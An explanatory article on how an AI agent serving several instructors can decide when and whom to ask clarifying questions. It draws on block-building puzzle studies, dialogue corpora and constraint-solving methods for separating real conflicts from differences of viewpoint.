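# How an AI agent that acts for several instructors should ask clarifying questions

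## What changes when one agent acts for several instructors?

An AI agent is a program that can talk to people and also carry out tasks for them, such as editing files, booking meetings, placing orders or steering a robot. Agents are now usually built around a large language model (LLM). People seldom tell an agent everything it needs to know for a task. One remedy is a *clarifying question*, which the agent asks to settle what people want before it acts.

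Developers have mostly built AI agents to serve one person at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that end up affecting other people, attributes this partly to the standard chat format, which has a single "user" role, and to training that teaches the model to respond to that one user. Clarification is fairly simple with one user, because that person usually knows what the instruction meant and can settle any doubt about it.

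In many jobs, several people each hold part of the requirements, and one agent has to carry out the whole. An *instructor* is a person who tells the agent what to do and holds part of the requirements. An instructor's *partial view* is the part that they know and the others may not. The agent is the *sole actor* when only it can change anything in the task. The *addressee* is the person the agent directs a question to. An agent with a single user never has to choose an addressee.

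### Three directors and one builder

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task of this kind and describes recordings of ten groups attempting it. Four people sit around a table with a pile of large Lego blocks. Three are directors, each with a tablet showing a different side view of the same target structure. The fourth is the builder, who has no picture of the target and is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. Everyone can see the board, talk and gesture, but the directors may not show their pictures to anyone. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a later study of language models in the same puzzle, states this last rule explicitly.

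The target fills a grid three cells wide, three deep and three layers high. It is made of square and rectangular blocks, with no gaps in the walls. The directors do not know which side of it they are looking at, so they have to work out in conversation how their pictures fit together.

Zhu and colleagues apply two standards to the result. The task is *complete* when all three directors agree that the finished structure is consistent with their views. The group is *successful* if the structure matches the side views that the computer generated. A group can therefore complete the task without succeeding if a director overlooks a wrong block and approves the structure.

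*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns the puzzle into a text simulation in which language models play the directors and the builder. On each turn, the builder can place or remove a block, or ask for clarification without moving anything.

CRAFT numbers the cells by row and column. From the builder's position, (0,0) is the far left corner and (0,2) is the far right. Director 1 faces the left wall, Director 2 the far wall, and Director 3 the right wall. Unlike the human directors, the simulated ones know which wall they face. Suppose one large orange block covers cells (0,0) and (0,1) in the bottom layer.

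| Director | Cells in view, from left to right | How the orange block looks |
|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | A small orange block in the left cell |
| Director 2 | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) | A large orange block across the left and middle cells |
| Director 3 | (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) | Out of sight |

Director 1 sees only the end of the block and calls it small, while Director 2 sees its full length and calls it large. Both describe their pictures accurately.

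Suppose the builder hears Director 1 first and puts a small orange block at (0,0). Director 1's picture now matches the board, and Director 1 will say so if asked. Director 2's picture does not match, and adding a second small block at (0,1) would not fix it, because the target has one long block across those two cells. The builder has to remove the small block, along with anything stacked on it by then, starting from the top, because CRAFT allows the builder to remove only the top block of a stack.

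### Four kinds of trouble

Instructions can be unclear for several reasons, which call for different questions. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer a useful starting list for software written by AI agents. They explain that written requirements can differ from what people intend because of omission, ambiguity, conflict or change.

A *missing requirement* is something the agent needs to know that nobody has stated. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a data store whose specification includes "put and get values" but not whether the values must survive a crash. In the puzzle, nobody tells the builder anything about cell (0,1) until Director 2 speaks.

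An *ambiguous requirement* is a stated requirement that can be read in more than one way. For example, "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team. Each team may find the phrase clear, in which case an agent that checks with only one of them will be told there is no ambiguity.

*ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents with one simulated user, separates the same two problems. Some of its test prompts have necessary constraints deleted, and others have exact terms replaced with vague ones such as "lookup list". The difference affects how an agent can phrase its question, because it can quote an ambiguous word back but must notice that a requirement is missing before it can ask about it.

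An *apparent conflict* is a set of statements that seem to clash but can all be satisfied once the agent allows for viewpoint or wording. For example, "small" and "large" both describe the orange block correctly from where the speakers sit. A *real conflict* is a set of requirements that no available action can satisfy together. Krentsel and colleagues mention a strict limit on response time and a rule that the system must encrypt every request, with no stated priority between them. That conflict is real only if the servers cannot encrypt every request within the time limit; otherwise, the system can meet both requirements.

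The puzzle contains no real conflict over the target, because the computer drew all three views from one structure. If the directors' instructions clash, the cause must be viewpoint, wording or a mistake. A real conflict would require different rules, such as Director 1 requiring a red block at (0,0) in the bottom layer and Director 2 requiring an orange one there. Only one block fits in that position, so explanation could not resolve the conflict.

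We can state the four troubles more exactly with set notation. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe each participant's private information as the set of goals that the participant cannot yet rule out. We can treat statements the same way, letting S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sets of structures that the three directors' statements permit. The builder is looking for a structure that is in all three sets, S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

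- If a requirement is missing, the overlap still holds several structures, and they call for different moves.
- If a statement is ambiguous, it has more than one candidate set, and the builder does not know which to use.
- In an apparent conflict the overlap is empty on the literal reading, but another fair reading of the same words leaves something in it.
- In a real conflict the overlap is empty on every fair reading.

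The word "small" contradicts Director 2's statement about the orange block if the builder takes it to mean "this block fills one cell". If it means "one cell of this block shows on my side", the long block fits both statements.

Change, the remaining item on Krentsel and colleagues' list, can cause any of these problems. People revise what they want as they see the work take shape. In a group, one instructor may revise a requirement while another still relies on the old version.

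### What the other instructors add

A single user is nearly always the right person to ask about what they said, but when there are several instructors, the one who raised a point may not have the answer. If the builder responds to Director 1's description by asking whether the block is really small, Director 1 will look at the tablet again and say yes. That answer is honest but doesn't help the builder, because Director 1's view doesn't show the block's length. Only Director 2 has that information. VanderHoeven and colleagues reprint a short exchange from the human recordings in which the builder asks a question after Director 1 has spoken and Director 3 answers it.

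Sometimes none of the instructors has the information the agent needs. In CRAFT, none of the three directors can see cells (1,1) and (2,1), yet the target may have blocks there and the completion score counts them. The builder can't find out about those blocks by asking the directors, so it wastes turns if it keeps asking.

Even an answer from someone who knows may not settle the matter for everyone. The networking team can tell the agent what it meant by "VIP traffic", but that doesn't establish what the billing team meant or permit the agent to overrule the billing team. Krentsel and colleagues reserve the word "stakeholders" for the people with authority to judge how the finished system behaves, resolve tradeoffs and revise the requirements. In a group, the person who knows a fact is often not the person with the authority to decide. So the agent needs *provenance*, a record of which instructor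 stated or owns each requirement. With that record, the agent can treat "the block is small" and "the block is large" as reports from two sides of a table rather than as a contradiction.

Agreement becomes partial in the same way. *Common ground* is what the participants accept and know each other to accept. Zhu and colleagues track it in the puzzle by labelling each belief shared by at least two people with the names of those who hold it. After the wrong move above, the builder and Director 1 have common ground about a small orange block, but Director 2 doesn't share it. A builder that mistook one director's agreement for the group's would keep stacking.

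An agent cannot assume that an instructor who says nothing agrees. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for assistants with several users. In one test, the assistant must arrange a meeting, but some participants do not give all their constraints at once and some have yet to reply, so it has to ask them. If it treats a person who has not answered as free at the proposed hour, it has invented a fact about them. The puzzle shows why silence is hard to interpret. When the builder announces a small orange block, Director 3's silence carries no information, since Director 3 cannot see that part of the structure. Director 2's silence might mean agreement, but it might equally mean that Director 2 was thinking about another block.

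But an agent cannot wait for everybody to comment on everything. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, classifies what an agent does at the first missing fact that could change the result. The agent may ask and wait, ask while going ahead, go ahead on an assumption with or without flagging it, or leave out the part that depends on the missing fact. Going ahead is sometimes right, but it is *premature action* when the agent could still get an answer that might change the right action enough to justify asking. Whether asking is justified depends on the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent can expect its decision to be with an answer than without it.

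When an agent has several instructors, it must decide whether to ask or act separately for each part of the job. Placing the small orange block at (0,0) is premature, because Director 2 is at the table and one answer would change the move. While that question is open, the agent can still place a block at (2,2) on a clear description from Director 3, who is the only one who sees that cell.

### Instructors who share a goal and instructors who do not

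So far, the directors in the puzzle have wanted the same thing and known different parts of it, but other groups of instructors want different things. Yang and colleagues distinguish these cases with the term *principal*, meaning a person the agent acts for and whose wishes count in their own right. An agent may consult five people and still have one principal, if the other four only supply information. In that case, each possible action *a* has a single value, u(a), and the agent looks for the action with the highest value. With several principals, each action has a separate value for each person, u₁(a), u₂(a) and so on, and switching to an action that raises one person's value may lower another's.

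In one of their test cases, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post progress updates to a personal blog. The assistant understands both requests but needs to know whose instructions take priority. Asking what either person meant wouldn't settle that.

Goals also affect how far the agent can trust an answer. VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that in tasks of this kind a listener can assume cooperative speech only when the participants share a goal. Director 2 has no reason to mislead the agent about an orange block, but someone who would prefer a later meeting might have some motive to exaggerate how busy the morning is.

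Instructors who share a goal can still have a real conflict. For example, two teams that both want a good product can set a time limit and an encryption rule that no available server can meet together. People with quite different aims may also make compatible requests. Still, the distinction between shared and differing goals limits what we can learn from the block puzzle. Its directors differ only in what they know, so it is good evidence about combining partial views but no evidence about whose wishes should prevail.

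In Slack, a workplace messaging service, people can tag an assistant called Slackbot into any team channel, so that everyone there works from the same answer. *GroupGPT* (2026), which proposes a design for group-chat assistants, describes the input as a chronological stream of messages, each labelled with its speaker. The assistant has to work out from that stream when to step in.

Such an assistant might be preparing the announcement of a software release. An engineer in San Francisco writes that the release goes live on Tuesday evening. A marketer in Tokyo wants the announcement to go out at release, on Wednesday morning. These could be the same time, so there may be no conflict, and the assistant should ask the engineer. A requirement is also missing, because nobody has said which customers should receive the announcement. A company lawyer who must approve the wording is in the channel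 but has not written anything. If the lawyer then says that nothing may go out before Friday and the marketer insists on Wednesday, the conflict is real, and the assistant has to find out who decides.

In a chat format, the record of who said what is easily lost. The model interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers put everyone's messages in the single user role and labeled each one with its writer's name. Those labels were the only record of who wrote what. An assistant that shortened the thread to "release Tuesday evening, announce Wednesday morning" would have dropped the two locations, and with them the evidence that the engineer and the marketer agreed.

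## What do recorded building conversations show about asking?

One way to learn how people ask clarifying questions is to record someone building what others describe. There are ten such recordings of the three-director puzzle. Much larger collections, with thousands of questions, record one instructor directing one builder, so the builders never had to choose whom to ask.

### Ten groups around a table

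Zhu and colleagues filmed each group from three angles and recorded its speech with one microphone on the table. The participants averaged 23 years old and each received 15 dollars. Nine groups finished within about 13 minutes. Group 7 worked for almost 54 minutes and never built a structure that matched all three views.

| Average per group | All ten groups | Without Group 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 min 44 s | 7 min 4 s |
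| Utterances | 311 | 190 |
| Builder actions | 48 | 33 |
| Gestures | 28 | 23 |

Group 7 produced 45 percent of all the utterances, so the right-hand column, which covers the other nine groups, better represents an ordinary group. In those nine groups, people spoke nearly six times for every block the builder placed, moved or removed, and a typical utterance was four or five words long. Group 7 produced nearly eight utterances per action, so it did not fail because people talked too little.

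Annotators then corrected an automatic transcript of the speech in the videos and wrote down each statement about how two blocks relate, with the time, the speaker and the side the speaker was looking from. They rebuilt the structure in a 3D tool as they watched, and software used this reconstruction to identify each placement, removal and move. For each gesture, including nods that showed agreement, they noted who made it, what it was directed at and whom it was for.

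Two people annotated each kind of evidence separately. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.97 for speech and 0.89 for the structure. For gestures, a different measure, also with a maximum of 1, put agreement at 0.85 for those both people had noticed, but only 0.50 when it included those one of them had missed. A builder could also miss a gesture, such as a nod, which may be the only answer a director gives.

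Zhu and colleagues designed the annotations to test how well programs track a group's shared beliefs. The annotations have no label for questions, so they don't show how often the builders asked or whom. They also rely on hindsight. When a director mentions a short red block, the software uses the builder's next actions to work out which red block the director meant. The builder had to decide without that information, so they may have needed to ask.

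### Twenty-three turns before one move

Nath and colleagues reprint an excerpt from one recording in which the participants take 23 turns, over about 30 seconds, to settle a single action before the builder removes one short red block. That is roughly four times the usual amount of talk per action.

VanderHoeven and colleagues name the speakers in the closing lines. Director 1 says, "The long," and the builder replies, "This is yellow." Director 1 treats this statement as a question and confirms the color, so the builder can stop worrying about that block.

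In the next turn, the builder repeats the settled fact ("So this is yellow"), asks which block has another color, and offers a guess ("Green?"). Repeating the fact gives anyone who disagrees a chance to object before the builder relies on it. If the guess is right, a director can confirm it with a single word.

Director 3 replies that the bottom block is green. This confirms the guess and shows the builder where the green block goes. The builder then takes off the red block to correct the block underneath it.

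VanderHoeven and colleagues explain that Director 1's information was true and new to the builder but left the color of the bottom block open, so several structures still fitted it. The builder asked before stacking anything more on top of the mistake, and Director 3's answer ruled out the wrong structures.

The builder also didn't address anyone by name. This works well at a table, because all three directors hear the question and whoever can see the block can answer within a second or two. An agent that exchanges separate messages with three people has no shared conversation in which to ask. Researchers picked this one exchange as an illustration, so it shows that people use the tactic, but not how common or successful it is.

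### One builder and one architect

The best-known of the larger collections is the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Narayan-Chen and colleagues published in 2019. According to *MDC-R* (2025), which adds new annotations to part of it, the corpus contains 509 conversations between two people. An architect and a builder work together in the video game's world of colored blocks. The architect can see the target structure and everything the builder does, but only the builder, who cannot see the target, can place and remove blocks.

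This arrangement makes some questions unnecessary. *BAP v2* (2025), a framework for training builder programs on the same conversations, notes that architects mostly phrase instructions from the builder's point of view and often keep typing while the builder is working. One architect added "so it will look like a v" partway through a building sequence. A builder who waits a moment may get a missing detail without asking. The three directors can watch the board too, but each can check only part of what the builder does.

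In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted all 4,904 builder utterances in the corpus into eight types.

| Type of utterance | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an instruction | "What color?" | 914 | 18.6% |
| Question about the whole task | "What are we building?" | 252 | 5.1% |
| Verification question | "Is this the cross you wanted?" | 1,021 | 20.8% |
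| Showing understanding | "Knew what you meant" | 1,296 | 26.4% |
| Greeting | "Ready?" | 808 | 16.5% |
| Status update | "I don't have enough green to continue." | 101 | 2.1% |
| Suggestion | "we can just go step by step" | 59 | 1.2% |
| Other | "I got my first job from Minecraft." | 453 | 9.2% |

Shi and colleagues count the first two rows as clarifying questions. Together these make up 24 percent of what builders typed, or a little over two per conversation. The figure is slightly too high because it includes questions such as "What's next?", which builders use to get another instruction, not to clear up doubt about the last one.

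Builders asked nearly as many verification questions, to check whether a move they had just made was right. So they didn't always ask before building. Checking afterwards makes sense when a wrong block is quick to remove and the architect, who sees the whole target, can spot the mistake at once. It is much less reliable with three directors, since Director 1 would sincerely approve the wrong small orange block.

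### What builders ask about

Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, collected a larger set of instructions for IGLU, a series of research competitions on agents that follow instructions in a block world. They began with full games, in which online workers took turns as architect or builder. In 47 completed games, with a median length of about an hour, builders asked 126 clarifying questions.

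They simplified the task to gather data faster. One worker built freely for a minute and then wrote an instruction for rebuilding the result. A second worker tried to follow the instruction or, if it was unclear, marked it as such and wrote a question. This happened with 1,056 of 8,136 instructions, or 13 percent.

Most questions were about the color or number of blocks, the direction to build in, or which existing block the instruction referred to. One worker, told to destroy three stacked red blocks, asked which three of the four to destroy. Another was told to build yellow blocks "across the north" and asked how many.

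A builder has to settle all of these details before making a move. An agent can therefore find many gaps mechanically, by listing what its next action requires and checking which items nobody has supplied. In the three-director puzzle, the list would be color, size, position and layer. This method won't catch a requirement that isn't on the list, such as a whole feature nobody has mentioned.

People ask far more when the task itself is unfamiliar. *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021) presents the HuRDL corpus, in which 22 people each steered a robot around a virtual spacecraft. They had to put away six tools with invented names, which lay among twelve other objects, and some of the containers were locked. A member of the research team played a remote Commander, who answered questions but generally gave only minimal information.

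The participants asked 760 questions in 13 hours, or about one a minute, and 68 percent of their utterances were questions. They asked where things were, what they looked like, how to open the lockers and what to do next. Nearly three quarters of the questions were open, and the rest asked the Commander to confirm a guess. Gervits and colleagues attribute the large share of open questions to the objects being unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of a "sonic optimizer" has little basis for a guess, whereas the builder at the table could look at the blocks and guess green.

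Among participants whose Commander took the lead, those who devoted more of their questions to locations did worse at the task (a correlation of −0.72). Gervits and colleagues point out that the Commander did not know where the objects were, so "Where is X?" was generally a wasted question. The correlation is based on about ten people, and participants who were already lost may have asked more about locations. Still, participants clearly kept asking someone who didn't have the answer. They had nobody else to ask, whereas an agent with three instructors can often ask another one.

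Builders in the two Minecraft collections asked between two and three clarifying questions per game, while the HuRDL participants asked 34 questions each. An agent therefore has no single human rate of asking to use as a target.

### Early programs that predicted when to ask

Before developers could use a large language model as the builder, researchers trained smaller programs on these corpora to predict when a person would ask. Shi, Feng and Lipani's program chose between acting, asking for clarification and saying something else. It matched the human builder in 80 percent of test cases, but a program that always chose to act would have scored 75 percent, because the human had acted in 1,616 of the 2,145 cases.

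The program recognized 64 percent of the moments when the human builder had asked for clarification. We calculate from the reported results that only about a third of the clarification questions it predicted came when the builder had actually asked for clarification. Most of the others came when the builder had typed something else, such as a greeting or a verification question.

The IGLU programs instead had to predict whether a worker had marked an instruction as unclear. Researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged instructions that were unclear with the share of unclear instructions that the program flagged. A perfect score is 1. Mohanty and colleagues report 0.732 for BERT, a language model from 2018, when it worked from the instruction alone. A program that also took in the grid of blocks scored 0.757. BERT scored 0.761 when the researchers added a plain-language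 description of the blocks already in place.

The improvement makes sense because the same instruction can be clear in one situation and unclear in another. An agent told to "remove the red block" can act if there is one red block, but should ask which one if there are four.

Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023) came third in the 2022 competition with a score of 0.757 (*When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*). All the entries on the leaderboard they reproduce scored between 0.751 and 0.766. Teams using different methods may have scored so similarly because the human labels they were trying to predict limit how well any method can do.

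For each unclear instruction, these programs ranked a pool of questions that people had already written. The best method that Shi, Ramos and colleagues found simply matched words between the instruction and the question. When no words matched, it put the shortest questions first, on the assumption that short questions are more general and so more likely to fit. Language models can now write their own questions, so the harder problem that remains is deciding when to ask.

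### How people and language models differ

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines how human builders and language models respond to ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end" when the words could refer to two or more things. The study used 100 conversations from the Minecraft corpus. Annotators had found 24 ambiguous references to something earlier in the conversation and 16 to something in the block world.

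The human builders asked 182 clarifying questions in these conversations, but Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous reference that came close to being the subject of one. Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect types "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers. Builders instead asked about details the architect had left out, such as a block's color or orientation. They also interrupted to guess the rest of the plan, for example by asking whether they were going to repeat the same structure on the other side. The models did not do this, nor did they build something and then ask "like that?"

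The researchers gave each model the conversation up to the chosen points, then counted how many questions it asked and how many of those addressed one of the 16 ambiguous references to the block world.

| Builder | Questions in all | Questions about an ambiguous reference to the block world |
|---|---|---|
| Human builders | Not part of this count | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
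| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

Some of the models' questions look useful. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the model asked whether this meant a mirror image. The human builder went ahead without asking and later had to revise the work extensively.

But the comparison was uneven because the models, unlike the human builders, were told they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear. The models' answer format also had a space for one. Only one person judged which questions were relevant. Nobody answered the models' questions, so the study can't show how much work asking them would have saved.

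Madge and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models ask more. The three Llama 2 rows support this, because only the prompting changes between them. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because the models differ greatly in size and Llama 3.2, which the paper groups with the reasoning models, asked only two more questions than plain Llama 2. All of these models are much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026.

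The human results suggest that a builder should ask about an ambiguous phrase only when its possible readings would lead to different actions. More phrases will meet this condition when there are several instructors. If an architect who sees the whole target says "That's perfect," the builder doesn't need to ask what the phrase covers. But from Director 1, it might cover the entire layer or only the wall that Director 1 can see, and the builder should act differently in each case.

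### Can an agent learn when to ask by copying people?

In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) doubt that a program can learn from recordings when a person would ask a question. A recording shows only what one person did at each moment. Another builder given the same instruction might have asked a question, or a different one. If the recorded builder went ahead without asking, a program trained on the recording will learn that acting was right and asking was wrong, even where both were reasonable.

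Madureira and Schlangen compare such a program to an overhearer, who listens to a conversation without taking part. The participants shape what they say for each other and can check whether they've been understood. The overhearer can only guess what each of them understood, and the transcript doesn't record how unsure the builder felt before deciding.

Researchers ran a small pilot to see how much people vary in when they ask for clarification. They used CoDraw, a game in which one person describes a clip-art scene and another reconstructs it. They picked 90 moments, and in half of them the original player had asked for clarification. Three annotators read the conversation up to each moment, looked at the unfinished scene and decided what they would do. The share of moments at which an annotator asked ranged from 36 to 85 percent. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was only 0.18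 on Cohen's kappa, and it fell to 0.06 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator.

The annotators' average F1 score for matching the original player was 0.51. Madureira and Schlangen note that this is not much better than trained models, which had reached 0.41 on the game. The two scores are hard to compare, because half of the pilot's moments contained a question, whereas questions make up only about 11 percent of what followers say in the game as a whole. But someone who asked at every moment in the pilot would score 0.67. The annotators scored lower than that, so they could evidently tell little from the transcript about when the original player would ask.

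The pilot was small, with three annotators recruited for convenience, and Madureira and Schlangen call its findings preliminary. Some of the disagreement may also come from the set-up, since the annotators were overhearers themselves. They agreed slightly more with one another than with the player who had been there.

Even when people disagree about when to ask, their questions can show a program what to ask about. Madureira and Schlangen distinguish an utterance's *clarification potential*, everything someone could ask about it, from a *clarification need*, what a particular person finds worth asking. Recordings are a much better guide to the potential than to the need. The IGLU workers' questions mostly fell under four topics, and an agent can learn to look for those four kinds of missing information whether or not a particular worker would have asked about them.

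Researchers could also collect better labels by showing annotators several possible questions and asking which would be acceptable at that point, as Madureira and Schlangen suggest. A program trained on the answers would learn a range of reasonable behavior instead of one person's choice. The IGLU task already does part of this, because its workers judged whether an instruction was clear enough to follow. That may be one reason programs trained on IGLU scored higher than those trained on CoDraw, although the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

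An agent doesn't need to ask exactly when a person would, because people also make poor choices about asking. Examples are the builder who had to revise the mirrored structure and the robot operators who kept asking the Commander about locations. Gervits and colleagues add that some good human questions would be bad ones for a robot. A person can use almost any answer to "What does it look like?", but a robot may be unable to interpret the reply and would do better to ask about a feature it can detect. Developers can train an agent on how well its questions turn out instead of training it to copy people, provided that a person or a realistic simulation can answer them.

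Imitation is even harder with several instructors, because the builder could put the same question to any one director or to all of them, and the recording shows only the option the builder chose. The ten groups' 479 builder actions would be very few examples to learn from, even if the annotations marked the questions.

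## How can the agent tell a real conflict from a difference of viewpoint?

Recordings of people cannot teach an agent exactly when to ask, but an agent can often work out for itself whether its instructors' statements fit together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each statement together with who made it.
2. Translate it into a frame of reference that all the statements share, such as the builder's grid or a single time zone.
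3. Turn it into a *constraint*, a rule that every possible action either meets or breaks.
4. Test whether at least one available action meets all the constraints.

If some action passes, the instructors' requirements are compatible, even if their words seem to clash. If none passes, the agent returns to the second and third steps to look for another fair reading of what the instructors said. The conflict is real only if no action passes under any fair reading.

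### The orange block

Zhu and colleagues kept a similar record when they annotated the puzzle videos. In one example, Director 2 mentions a small blue block next to a green one. They recorded this as nextto(BlueShortBlock, GreenShortBlock) and noted that it holds on Director 2's side. The director never gave the green block's size. Annotators could watch the video, but an agent that filled in "short" during the conversation would be adding its own requirement.

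For the orange block, the agent should keep both directors' descriptions, "small" and "large", note which wall each director faces, and then work out what each description means on the grid.

| Speaker | Description | Meaning on the grid, bottom layer | Orange blocks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Small, in the left cell | An orange block fills (0,0) and stops before (1,0) | A short block at (0,0), or a long one across (0,0) and (0,1) |
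| Director 2 | Large, across the left and middle cells | One orange block fills (0,0) and (0,1) | A long block across (0,0) and (0,1) |
| Director 3 | None | No constraint | Either |

The long block fits both descriptions, so the conflict dissolves.

An interpretation is fair only if the speaker could have meant it. Director 1 sees the block end-on, and from there a long block looks like a short one, so a difference of viewpoint can explain a disagreement about its length. No such difference justifies reading "at least 40 seats" as "30 would do". If the agent keeps reinterpreting instructions until they all agree, it will explain away real conflicts.

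The human directors made the translation harder because they didn't know which wall they were looking at. If an agent knows which three walls the pictures show but not which director has which picture, it has six ways to match the directors to the walls. The directors' statements conflict only if they can't all be true under any of the six.

An agent may also not notice that a statement has two readings. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, describe VERIMED, a system for detecting such ambiguity. It uses a language model to translate a requirement into formal logic five separate times. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all hold at once, then searches for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids.

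They tried this on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood, and 12 produced translations with different meanings. One of these gave a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C, and its translations differed on whether the range included its endpoints. The solver identified those two temperatures as the cases to clear up. For "small", the case to clear up would be the long block, which one reading allows and the other rules out.

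This method finds only the readings the model comes up with, so the billing team's meaning of "VIP traffic" might never appear among the five. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements, its translations matched one another, but they could all still have differed from what the hospital wanted. VERIMED therefore shows the new wording to a person for review.

The record of who said what also protects against conflicts the agent has invented. Krentsel and colleagues describe agents that act as if someone had stated a requirement when nobody had, such as a rule that a data store must delete entries after thirty days. That rule would conflict with an instructor's wish to keep everything. If no instructor stated one of the conflicting constraints, the agent should suspect an error in its own record before it reports a disagreement.

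### Three wishes and three rooms

Suppose A, B and C share an agent that books a room for their workshop. A wants at least 40 seats, B wants to spend at most €500, and C wants a Friday. Three rooms are available.

| Room | A: at least 40 seats | B: at most €500 | C: Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: 50 seats, €450, Thursday | Yes | Yes | No |
| R2: 30 seats, €400, Friday | No | Yes | Yes |
| R3: 60 seats, €900, Friday | Yes | No | Yes |

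Room R1 suits A and B, R2 suits B and C, and R3 suits A and C. An agent that compared their wishes two at a time would find no conflict, because each pair has a room in common, but no room suits all three.

The conflict exists only if these are the only rooms and the agent has correctly interpreted what each person wants. A fourth room with 45 seats for €480 on a Friday would resolve it. It would also be resolved if C said "Friday" only to rule out the start of the week, because R1 would then suit everyone. Before telling three people that they disagree, an agent should check that its list of options is complete and that it has understood what each person wants.

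He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that such cases can occur with much longer lists of statements. For any N of three or more, they construct N(N − 1)/2 statements, any two of which can be true together, though not all of them can. They compare this to coloring a network so that neighbors have different colors.

A timetable works the same way. Suppose three meetings must all fall on different days and only two days are free. Each pair of meetings has a rule that the two must fall on different days. Any two of these three rules can hold together, but all three cannot. With four meetings and three free days there are six rules, and any five can hold together, so an agent that only checked up to five rules at a time would miss the conflict.

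Checking pairs also becomes less reliable as the list grows. Thirty statements make 435 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A checker that wrongly reports a conflict for one compatible pair in a hundred would raise about four false alarms on average when given 30 compatible statements. If its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 1 percent chance of raising none.

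Several recent tools for software requirements compare two requirements at a time. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) defines a conflict as a relation between two requirements. The prompt in *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) gives a model one "anchor" requirement and one candidate to compare with it.

*ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that checks every pair of requirements from separate negotiations to see whether meeting one would make the other impossible or materially harder. That looser test might catch the tension between A's 40 seats and B's €500, since large rooms tend to cost more. But it could also flag the two requirements when a large, cheap room was available.

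### Whose wishes clash?

The agent also needs to know which statements cause the conflict. A *minimal unsatisfiable set* is a group of constraints that no available action can meet together, but if any one constraint is removed, some action can meet the rest. In the room example, that set is {A, B, C}.

*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes a simple way to find such a set, which is to delete constraints as long as the remainder still conflicts. Suppose a fourth person, D, wants a projector, and every room has one. The agent starts with all four wishes and tries leaving out each in turn:

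- Without D's wish, the other three still conflict, so the agent drops it for good.
- Without A's wish, R2 would do, so A's wish stays in.
- Without B's wish, R3 would do, so B's wish stays in.
- Without C's wish, R1 would do, so C's wish stays in.

The remaining wishes belong to A, B and C. Because the agent recorded who wanted what, it can tell whom the conflict concerns and does not need to ask D.

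There may be more than one such set. Suppose D instead needs step-free access, which only R2 has. A's wish rules out R2, so A and D conflict directly, while A, B and C still conflict. The deletion method returns only one of these sets, depending on the order of deletion. An agent that stopped after finding one set could open a discussion among A, B and C without telling D, even though the discussion affects D's needs.

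*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) explains how these sets relate to the possible ways out. To remove every conflict, the agent must drop at least one wish from each minimal unsatisfiable set. Here, the minimal options are to drop A's wish alone, B's and D's together, or C's and D's together. Listing these options doesn't settle whose wish the agent should drop.

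For longer lists, He and colleagues use an established search procedure called QuickXplain, which splits the list in half. If one half conflicts by itself, the procedure searches within that half. Sometimes neither half does. In the projector example, A and D are compatible, and so are B and C, but the four wishes together conflict. The procedure then holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other, and then does the reverse. If every check is correct, the number of checks grows roughly with k log n, where n is the length of the list and k is the number of statements in the conflict.

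Instructors rarely state everything at once, so an agent can repeat the test after each new statement. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a model's successive answers to related questions. After each answer is added to a set of constraints, a solver checks whether the whole set can still be satisfied. The first time it can't, the solver returns a group of constraints that conflict.

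In the room example, A's and B's wishes leave only R1, and the test first fails when C asks for a Friday. Every minimal conflict then must include C's wish, since the earlier wishes were compatible. But C is no more responsible than the others, because if C had spoken first and B last, the test would have failed at B's budget.

### Lessons from requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system should do. Researchers in the field have long had to combine requirements from people who see a system differently. They call a partial specification of the system from one perspective a *viewpoint*. For example, an analyst who interviews two people about a meeting scheduler can model each account separately and then look for parts that match but have different names.

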